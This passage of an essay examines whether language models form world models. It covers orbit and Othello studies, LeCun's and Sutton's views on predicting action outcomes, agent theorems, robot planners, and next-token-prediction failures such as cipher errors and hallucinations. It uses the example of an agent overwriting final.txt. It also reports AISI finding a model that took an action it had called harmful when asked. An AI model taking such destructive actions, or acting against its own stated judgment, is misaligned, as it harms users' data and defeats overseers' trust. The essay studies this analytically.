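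As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method. The same search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. So the test can be passed, although being given the right quantities was a considerable advantage. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which affect each other's motion much more, and again got a meaningless formula. They conclude that such networks behave as if they had learned separate rules for separate tasks.

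Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how coordinates were turned into tokens. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training it had no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Even after training, its map of space was rough, with an R² of 0.86. A network that cannot represent distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

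Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When the network received up to 100 earlier positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it received only two positions, the reverse was true, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

The second result is less surprising than it sounds. With equal time steps, a planet's next position is roughly twice its current position, minus its previous one, plus a term proportional to its acceleration. A network given only two positions must therefore compute something close to the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) argues that researchers should check that a supposed world model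 isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task, and the two-position network might not pass that check.

The network with the ellipses had the less general model, but it made better long-range predictions because its method was less sensitive to noise. Kepler's rules, fitted to our own planets, show the limits of such a model. They correctly imply that a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take eight years to complete an orbit. If the Sun were four times as heavy, Newton's law would give four years, but the fitted rule would still give eight.

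Nobody thinks Kepler was unintelligent because he didn't have Newton's law. People often get by with partial models, like a commuter who knows one route to work and is lost when the road closes. So a partial model is poor evidence that intelligence is missing. The comparison with Kepler fits Liu and colleagues' network better than the original network. Kepler had one set of rules for all the planets, whereas the original network's answers implied a different law of gravity for each sample.

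### From small networks to large models

Most of these networks were small and learned from a single kind of sequence. The Othello network shows that next-token prediction can produce a world model that the network uses, but the shortest-path taxi network shows that excellent predictions don't guarantee a good one. We can't infer from either result whether a language model trained on trillions of words, including physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan, has a good world model.

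Outside researchers usually can't examine the activations of the leading models, so they test behaviour. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits where among three people. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it treated further statements the same way for both sets only 21 per cent of the time. In their 2025 orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) orbits with ten force values each and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was surely in the models' training data, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may not have identified this as a problem where the law applied.

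Later models do better on related tests. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could infer the layout of an unfamiliar space from random walks through it and then use that layout. Many of the GPT-5 and Gemini reasoning models did markedly better than open models, especially when the space was a simple line, but none fully solved the task.

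Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models' probability estimates fit together. Suppose a part came from machine A with probability 0.7 and machine B with probability 0.3, and that 10 per cent of A's parts and 40 per cent of B's are faulty. The part's overall chance of being faulty must then be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. Potash asked for the separate probabilities and the overall one in different conversations, so a model could not adjust one answer to match another. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent of seven models, with an average discrepancy of 0.08 in log-odds, which in this example is roughly the difference between 19 and 20 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 came next with 0.12. A model can be consistent and still wrong, but for every model, larger discrepancies tended to go with larger errors.

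A more direct method is to have a model write its world model down. For *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write formal descriptions of games as code that a computer could run. Of 135 descriptions, 134 passed the validity checks, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' own. When the structure differed, it was most often because the model had added to it. When all five models differed from the reference on the same game, the researchers thought the game probably had several reasonable descriptions. The models also disagreed with each other about more open-ended situations. Ten of Claude's eleven descriptions included chance, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A street map can be checked against the streets, but most of what people write about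 may have no single correct model to compare with.

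## Can language models predict the outcomes of their own actions?

A network that represents an Othello board represents the current state of the game. Acting well also requires some ability to predict how an action would change a situation. An agent that overwrites final.txt may lack this ability, called action-outcome prediction. Some researchers think intelligence requires it. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known critics of language models, say that language models can't do it.

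### State, action, next state

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, says that everybody in AI talks about agentic systems, but "almost none of those systems" can predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He called acting without such predictions a very bad and possibly dangerous way to produce an action.

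In LeCun's definition, a world model takes the current state of the world and an action you imagine taking, and predicts the state that would result:

s′ = f(s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. If chance plays a part, f gives a probability for each possible next state. The weather program from earlier has no input a. It predicts tomorrow's weather from today's, so it can't predict the effect of an action.

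Because the action is only imagined, an agent can try out a plan without carrying it out. It computes s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on for H steps. It then picks the actions whose final predicted state is closest to the goal g:

(a₁, …, a_H) = arg min D(s_H, g),

where D measures how far a state is from the goal. For the folder with draft.txt, notes.txt and an old final.txt, two of the possible plans look like this:

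| Plan | Predicted folder |
|---|---|
| Rename draft.txt to final.txt | notes.txt, final.txt (the draft) |
| Rename final.txt to old-final.txt, then draft.txt to final.txt | notes.txt, old-final.txt, final.txt (the draft) |

An agent with a good f can predict that the shorter plan will erase the old file. Whether that loss affects its choice depends on D. If D checks only that final.txt contains the draft, both plans fully reach the goal, and an agent that prefers short plans will overwrite the old file even though it predicts the loss.

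The computation needed for planning also grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten possible commands at each step, there are a hundred two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans, so a planner has to search selectively or plan in bigger steps.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that people plan like this whenever they face a new situation, and that "there's no search in a pure LLM". He grants that in some systems a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network chooses the best, but he does not count these as pure language models. It is less clear how he should classify an agent that writes "this would overwrite final.txt" and then chooses another command. The forecast is in words and the search is very short, but s′ = f(s, a) does not require f to be a separate component.

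LeCun's main reason for doubting language models concerns the physical world. A network can give every possible next word a probability because a vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable details, much as the gas law PV = nRT predicts pressure without the positions of the molecules.

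In a debate reported by The Decoder, he also argued that a person would need half a million years to read a language model's training text, but that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, and understands far more about objects. No robot, by contrast, can clear a dinner table. His opponent, the Google physicist Adam Brown, pointed out that models solve mathematical olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

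I don't think counting bytes gets LeCun very far.

Successive images are nearly identical, so most of their bytes are redundant, and children born blind still learn that dropped things fall. The argument about video frames is stronger, but it applies more to robots than to coding agents. When an agent renames a file, the result comes back as text, which is what language models are trained to predict.

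### Surprise

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a different complaint in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. He said that language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but not what will happen. People have models of the world, but he thinks a system doesn't acquire one by mimicking people.

Patel objected that a language model can answer if you ask what it expects a user to say next. Sutton replied that the answer is not a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not be surprised, or change, if the user says something else. For Sutton, a real prediction is one that the system checks against events and learns from.

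Patel then asked whether next-token prediction is exactly that. Sutton said no, because the next token is what the model should say, which is an action and not the world's response to it. Patel seems to have been talking about a model's initial training and Sutton about its use.

Neither of them mentioned the tokens that an agent's harness appends after running a command. Those tokens do come from the world. The network can compute a probability for each of them, as it did for the words of a document, although the software normally doesn't use these probabilities. If a command fails with "Permission denied" and the model had given "Permission" a low probability, its loss on that token was high. In this sense, an agent can be surprised by what its command did. The high loss doesn't change the model's weights, but the error message is now in its input and can change its next command.

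Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens is also less sharp than it sounds, because people write down what happened. Bug reports, laboratory notes and saved terminal sessions all record actions followed by their results. A network has to predict those results from the actions, at least roughly, to lower its loss on them. The record is uneven, because people report a command that wiped a disk more often than the thousands that worked as expected, and they rarely write down ordinary physical outcomes, such as a cup staying where they put it. Dubois (2026) goes further in *From Tokens to States*, calling language models a special case of world models.

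*Sutton's View* (2025) uses a boiling pot to question whether describing a consequence is as good as understanding it. Asked what will happen if you touch the pot, a language model will say that you'll burn your skin. That answer is weak evidence of understanding, because the model may have read it many times. Since s′ = f(s, a), a better test is to vary the state and the action. The answer should change if you are wearing an oven glove, or if the pot came off the stove three hours ago. A system that gets such variations right has something that works like f, though it may lack other abilities.

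About a week after the interview, Patel (2025) replied more carefully in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He agreed that developers do not specifically train language models to model how their actions will affect the world. But he argued that if we deny that they have a world model for that reason, we define the term by the process we think it takes to build one and ignore what the models can do. He also thinks that imitating people prepares models well for learning from results. The Go program AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero, which started without them, was better.

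Patel conceded that a language model trained by reinforcement learning gets about one bit of information from an episode that may be tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas an animal learns from everything it observes along the way. The obvious remedy would be to train the model to predict all the tokens it receives from the world, but researchers have told him that the simplest version of this doesn't work very well.

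Sutton has since become warmer about language models but keeps his main objection. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, he calls them an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language and estimates that fluent language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He still objects that their weights never change in use. Javed, his co-founder of the company Oak Lab, acknowledges that new context changes a model's state and therefore its next prediction, which is close to Patel's point.

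Sutton now thinks the missing ability is learning a model and then planning with it. AlphaGo could plan because its programmers gave it the rules of Go. Sutton said no system had planned with a model it had learned, though he admitted that somebody could probably find an odd counterexample. Javed narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system has discovered for itself. Sutton's requirement is stricter than LeCun's definition of a world model. An agent with an accurate f that never changed would meet LeCun's definition, but Sutton would still say that it had stopped learning.

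### How much prediction is enough?

Action-outcome prediction is at most one of the things an intelligent system needs. A good flight simulator predicts what an aircraft will do after any movement of the controls, so it has an excellent f for flying, but it has no goals. If such prediction were enough for intelligence, the simulator would be intelligent, which neither LeCun nor Sutton would accept. LeCun wants f as part of a system that plans. Sutton uses McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and told Patel that something without goals is just "a behaving system".

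The ability to predict outcomes also comes in degrees. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A cook can predict what happens to an egg in boiling water without knowing any chemistry. LeCun himself remarks that quantum field theory could in principle describe a conversation, but psychology is much more practical. So the claim that a system "can't predict the outcomes of its actions" means little unless it specifies which outcomes, how far ahead and how accurately.

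The answer will differ between domains, even for the same system. A language model might reliably predict the effect of a rename command but have little idea how far a half-full bottle will slide when pushed, while the reverse might be true of a skilled carpenter.

People often fail the requirement to predict the outcomes of their own actions. Drivers brake hard on ice and are surprised when the car keeps going. Doctors often can't tell whether a drug will help a particular patient. Sutton and Javed offer a general explanation, the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent, if only because it contains other agents, so every agent has to rely on severe approximations. They see this as a reason to keep learning. If they are right, it is also a reason not to require an intelligent system to foresee everything it causes.

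Intelligence may not require predicting the outcomes of one's actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. An agent that keeps looking and reacting might behave intelligently without representing anything in advance. People do something similar when they catch a ball by running so that it stays at a steady angle in their view.

### What a competent agent must contain

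Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that Brooks's suggestion fails for agents that are good enough at a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem is about an idealised setting:

- The environment has a finite number of states. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and there is some way to get from any state to any other.
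- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- The agent sees the complete state and does not choose at random. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Anyone who can watch what such an agent does when given different goals can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

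|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The method makes the agent bet on the outcomes of its own actions. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door, which opens 70 per cent of the time. We give it the goal that, over ten separate pushes, the door either opens at most k times or opens more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these alternatives. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the more likely one. When k is 6, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6", which has a probability of 0.65. When k is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a probability of 0.62. From this switch, we can tell that the door opens about seven times in ten, even if we can't find that number represented anywhere in the robot.

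For this door, an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of up to 101 sub-goals gives an estimate within 0.07 of the truth. With δ = 0.9, which means the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, the error can be as large as 0.20. If the agent still has δ = 0.9 on goals with 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.02, so here longer goals improve the estimate more than a higher success rate does.

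Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only goals it must reach with its next action, no procedure can recover even part of the environment's probabilities from its behaviour. Such an agent can be optimal without a world model, so Brooks's view could still hold for agents of this kind.

Under the formula, a highly competent agent could also have learned nothing about a rare disaster. Suppose that an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing one. With the same δ of 0.1 and 101 sub-goals, the permitted error is about 0.005, nearly five times that probability. The theorem also assumes a way back from every state, so it doesn't apply where an action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file that nobody can recreate.

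Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents did not satisfy the theorem's conditions because they failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

Language-model agents don't satisfy the conditions either, because they usually sample their tokens at random and see only a small part of the computer they work on. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that sample their actions and to environments they see only in part. For agents that sample, the proof requires a success rate above half the best possible, and the estimate is less precise. Cifuentes also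 showed that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough.

The theorem covers any architecture, so it applies to language models as much as to LeCun's designs. LeCun can use it to argue that an agent without a world model will fail at some long tasks, and Richens and colleagues think it strengthens the case for explicitly building in a world model. But LeCun's opponents can reply that a language model trained until it succeeds at such tasks will have acquired a world model on the way. Which of these describes current agents depends on how reliable they are.

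Richens and colleagues say that the agent's choices encode a world model, but that the agent may not use it for planning. Their proof depends only on what the agent does, so even an enormous table like Block's would "encode" a world model if it listed the best action for every goal and every history. If intelligence depends on the right inner process, the theorem is not enough to show that an agent is intelligent.

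### Robots that predict

LeCun's own approach has produced systems that do what he asks for. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that first learned to fill in missing parts of videos. This gave it no way to predict the effects of actions, so researchers trained a second network on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. Given the current image and a possible movement, this network predicts an abstract representation of the next image. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible movements, picks those whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, makes the first movement and plans again.

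The researchers compared it with Octo, which learned to imitate demonstrations by people operating robots. Both controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each.

| Task | Octo (imitates) | V-JEPA 2 (predicts and plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
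| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Octo had trained on far more robot data, so the result favors prediction over imitation, at least for robot arms handling cups. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing each movement took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds with their own model, and the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. That supports LeCun's view that a planner should predict an abstract description instead of the whole picture.

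The comparison has limits. For picking up and placing objects, researchers supplied much of the plan by giving the system pictures of two intermediate stages along with the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the system had trouble predicting which way the arm would move. Its predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went.

In another experiment, the researchers used the video network to predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The best earlier system, built on a language model with several times as many weights, did so 27.6 per cent of the time. The experiment tests prediction of physical events, but those events are somebody else's actions, and the language-model system dates from 2024.

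*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for long plans by stacking several world models. Each level takes steps twice as long as the level below and predicts in its own, more abstract terms. The top level plans a route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down. The bottom level chooses the movements. In a test where a simulated four-legged "ant" had to find its way through a maze using images, a single level succeeded 18 per cent of the time, while three levels succeeded 73 per cent of the time with less computing. The higher levels kept the ant's position but lost most of the detail about its legs. Nobody had programmed them to do this, so it looks rather like the counterexample that Sutton expected.

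More levels did not always help. Three levels did badly on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train them properly. For real robot arms, Zhang and colleagues compared the system's plans with a human operator's actions in recorded videos, but did not run the plans on a robot.

The robot videos also exposed a weakness in prediction as a training task. The room, lighting and objects change between videos but hardly at all within one. The network learned to represent the background, which was easy to predict, and to ignore the arm, so its plans were no better than keeping still. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to infer the action taken between two successive states. Evidently a system, including one built to LeCun's designs, can get good at predicting the world while learning nothing about how its own actions affect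 it.

### Games without instructions

Tests of language models as agents usually show whether the models succeeded, not what they expected to happen. Success can still be evidence of prediction if the task would be very hard without it. Patel and Brown both cite olympiad mathematics, but Sutton makes the good point that the rules of mathematics are known in advance, so the consequences can be computed. In the empirical world, he says, "you have to learn the consequences".

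ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, is a fairer test of this. It consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. When LeCun gave his lecture at Brown a week later, the evidence supported his view for tasks of this kind.

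By November he no longer did. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A deployed model's weights do not change while it plays, so anything it learns about a new game has to be in its context. Language models adjust in this way without learning permanently, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that they make no changes when something unexpected happens.

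These scores don't show how the models succeed. An agent could make some progress in a simple game by repeating whatever worked last time, but these games require several steps in the right order, and Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that it is difficult to succeed reliably at such tasks without a world model. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly a third of the possible score depended on the software around the network.

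A grid game is much simpler than a physical setting such as a dinner table. It has few states, all visible, and a player can learn what an action does by trying it. Trial and error is a poor way to learn the effects of actions such as deleting files. The results are therefore little evidence against LeCun's claim about the physical world. But his broader claim, that almost no agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, now looks out of date for the best language models in small digital worlds.

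### Predicting and heeding

In terms of LeCun's planner, an agent may overwrite final.txt because f failed to predict the loss of the old file, or because D gave that loss no weight.

In one experiment with the ant in the maze, Zhang and colleagues turned off higher-level planning and let the bottom level plan alone. They kept its predictions the same and changed only how the planner measured distance to the goal, using a more abstract representation. With the best representation, the ant reached its goal more often, which shows that the predictions had been usable but the planner had evaluated them poorly.

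LeCun seems to accept that a world model isn't enough to make an agent safe. The Decoder reports that he wants future systems to have fixed objectives and guardrails that rule out certain actions. A guardrail against losing files would be part of D, and it would be only as reliable as f's predictions of file loss.

The simplest way to check whether a language model can predict the outcome of an action is to ask it. If we show it the same folder and the same command, and it correctly says that the old final.txt will be lost, then it can predict the outcome, at least when a question draws attention to it. But it may not have made that prediction while it was working. Similarly, someone who locks their keys in the car could have told you beforehand what would happen when they shut the door.

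The gap can also be in a model's values or motivation. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model it tested often called an action harmful when asked about it separately, but took that action during the test.

A more direct check would be to have the agent write down what it expects before each command, then compare this with the result. If it expects the old file to survive, its forecast is wrong. If it expects to lose the file and runs the command anyway, the fault is in how it chooses actions. Writing the forecast might also prevent the mistake, in which case the agent could predict the outcome but hadn't done so.

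## Which mistakes come from being trained to predict text?

If language models are fundamentally prediction engines, training them to predict the next token should give them particular weaknesses that researchers should be able to identify in advance. Several researchers have tried, and their results are the best evidence for the prediction-engine view.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed studying language models the way biologists study animals, by starting from the problem each has to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, and it remembers places better than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried food. For a language model, the problem is the one its training poses. The researchers distinguish the training objective, the training data and the design of the network, because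 each can produce its own errors. The way people grade a model's answers can produce errors too.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding takes the same steps for every message, so anyone who can decode one message should be able to decode another of the same length.

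*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the published version of the study, tested GPT-4 on messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of them when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13 per cent when the answer was an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The temperature was zero, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

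GPT-4 often replaced the right answer with a likelier one. In one message, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the letters of the message. The second is the probability of the answer as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. For an imperfect decoder, the second can matter a great deal. In the cipher, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq". Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed". If "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence, the products are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 50, and "chanted" has a probability of only 15 per cent. If the first factors were 0.999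 and 0.001, "chanted" would have a probability of 95 per cent. A model's errors can follow the same pattern even if the model doesn't carry out this calculation.

The bias makes sense as a product of the training objective, because leaning towards likely words when the evidence is unclear helps to predict ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues expect the same bias in any system that models the distribution of text, even if it doesn't predict one token at a time.

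Accuracy also depends on how common a task is in the training data. Some ciphers are much more common than others. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the usual textbook example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts, and fewer than 3 per cent with any other. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

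Having to answer at once handicapped GPT-4 more than a network design that gives it tokens instead of letters. It could spell 99.9 per cent of a list of single-token words, so it had the letters available. It did much better when it wrote out its steps, although it still did worse on unlikely answers and rare shifts.

Reasoning models write out their steps by default. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters. However, it used far more tokens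 on the second letters, and the gap reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

Tests of newer models have found a similar tendency to give familiar answers in other tasks. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes how o3 and Qwen3-32B gave the standard solutions to famous puzzles that the researchers had subtly altered. When a prompt said explicitly that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the model treated this as a typing error. For *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers replaced true facts in databases with false ones and asked models to answer from the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to look up one cell. Models lost much more accuracy on questions that required combining tables or longer reasoning. Stronger models lost less, but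 still lost some.

The best-known example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) found that, straight after the question, six of seven models gave walking a higher probability than driving. The researchers then varied the distance, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For both trips, the probability of walking relative to driving fell with distance along a curve of the same shape. The need to bring the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, when it should have made distance irrelevant.

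Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions with similar traps and gave them to twelve models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately selected questions that caused failures, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail on everyday questions. It's plausible that models learned to link short distances with walking from the many ordinary trips people write about, but neither car-wash experiment measured how often that pattern occurs in training text, so the evidence is less direct than for the ciphers.

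### The first step of a path

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that next-token prediction can cause a more serious failure, preventing a network from learning a simple task at all, even with plenty of examples of exactly that task.

Their task is to find a path. Several paths leave a starting point and never meet again. The network receives a shuffled list of the links, the starting point and the goal, and has to write out the path that leads to the goal. Suppose the links are 1→8, 7→2, 5→1, 9→4, 7→5 and 2→9, the start is 7 and the goal is 8. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. During training, the network receives the correct earlier part of the answer at every step, whatever it would have written itself:

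| Answer so far | Next token | How the network can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from the goal: 8, 1, 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the link that starts with 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Find the link that starts with 1 |

Only the choice of 5 requires looking ahead. Once the network has that number, it can get the rest of the answer by looking up one link at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

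The first choice is hard to learn, even though the network has a loss on that token too, because a partly correct method doesn't lower this loss. If tracing a path back takes five operations and the network could try ten candidates for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and only one gives the right answer. The later tokens could have guided the search, because each is a point on the path back. But the shortcut has already reduced their loss to almost nothing, so they no longer influence the weights. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also concludes that the network has to learn everything difficult about the task from one token.

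Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 of these problems until the networks fit the training examples perfectly. On new problems of the same size, the networks did no better than chance, choosing the right path about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, as one would expect if they had learned only to look up links.

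The training objective clearly caused this failure. Two quite different network designs, Mamba and the Transformer used in most language models, failed, but both learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. The researchers also hid the earlier part of the answer during training, so that the networks had to predict the whole path from the links alone. This was usually too hard to learn, but it worked on some of the easier graphs.

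More data of the same kind would not help, since the shortcut works on any number of examples, but different data can. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes networks that learned to find shortest paths from examples that showed the working before the answer. Oddly, the network trained on long-winded working did well on new graphs, while the one trained on efficient working did not.

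Network design can also matter if it changes the order in which a model writes. Diffusion language models start with blanks and can fill them in any order. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that they solve the path task, which is easy when worked backward from the goal. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that ordinary models become much less accurate if they have to give an answer before their reasoning, but diffusion models can settle the reasoning first even when the answer comes earlier on the page.

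Networks that learn the task in the original way still fail at it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls this failure a textbook case against next-token learning, and researchers now use it to test additions to the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that the network succeeds when it is also trained to predict the order in which later tokens will appear.

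A deployed model has an advantage because it can write the path backwards in its reasoning before giving the answer forwards. Reinforcement learning would favour this habit, since the model has to find the first step itself. Training on ordinary text also encourages some looking ahead, as with Haiku's planned rhymes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to stories. An author may need to know a character's history before writing the opening conflict, even though readers learn that history later. A network could learn to write endings that follow from the earlier text without learning to prepare for those endings. Its stories would then have arbitrary openings and contrived endings. They say this conjecture would be hard to test.

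### Birthdays and bluffing

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently.

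Their explanation starts from calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent, and so on for other percentages. Next-token prediction tends to make a base model calibrated, since matching the frequencies in the text gives the lowest loss. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the training text contains no errors,

err ≥ 2·err_v − V/E − δ.

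- err is the share of the base model's answers that are false.
- err_v is the model's error rate on an easier task, telling true answers from false ones. Half of the answers in this task are true and half are random false ones. The model counts as accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/E.
- V is the largest number of acceptable answers to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones.
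- δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers above the 1/E cut-off and how often those answers occur in the text.

Suppose 20 per cent of the questions are about people whose birthdays were not in the training data. The best the model can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the cut-off is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the model rejects every date, including the true one. It therefore misclassifies half of the answers for these people, and err_v is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each question has two acceptable answers, the true date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.005. If δ is zero, the model must give false answers at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.005 = 19.5 per cent of the time.

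You can estimate the share of birthdays missing from the training data from those that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine ten birthday notices, with four for Albert Einstein, four for Marie Curie, and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten notices are for people who appear only once, so you would estimate that about 20 per cent of further notices will be for someone new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Their exact theorem subtracts a correction for sample size. With 100 million notices and δ still zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18 per cent.

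A model may remember a fact perfectly well after seeing it only once. Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many others the model has never seen.

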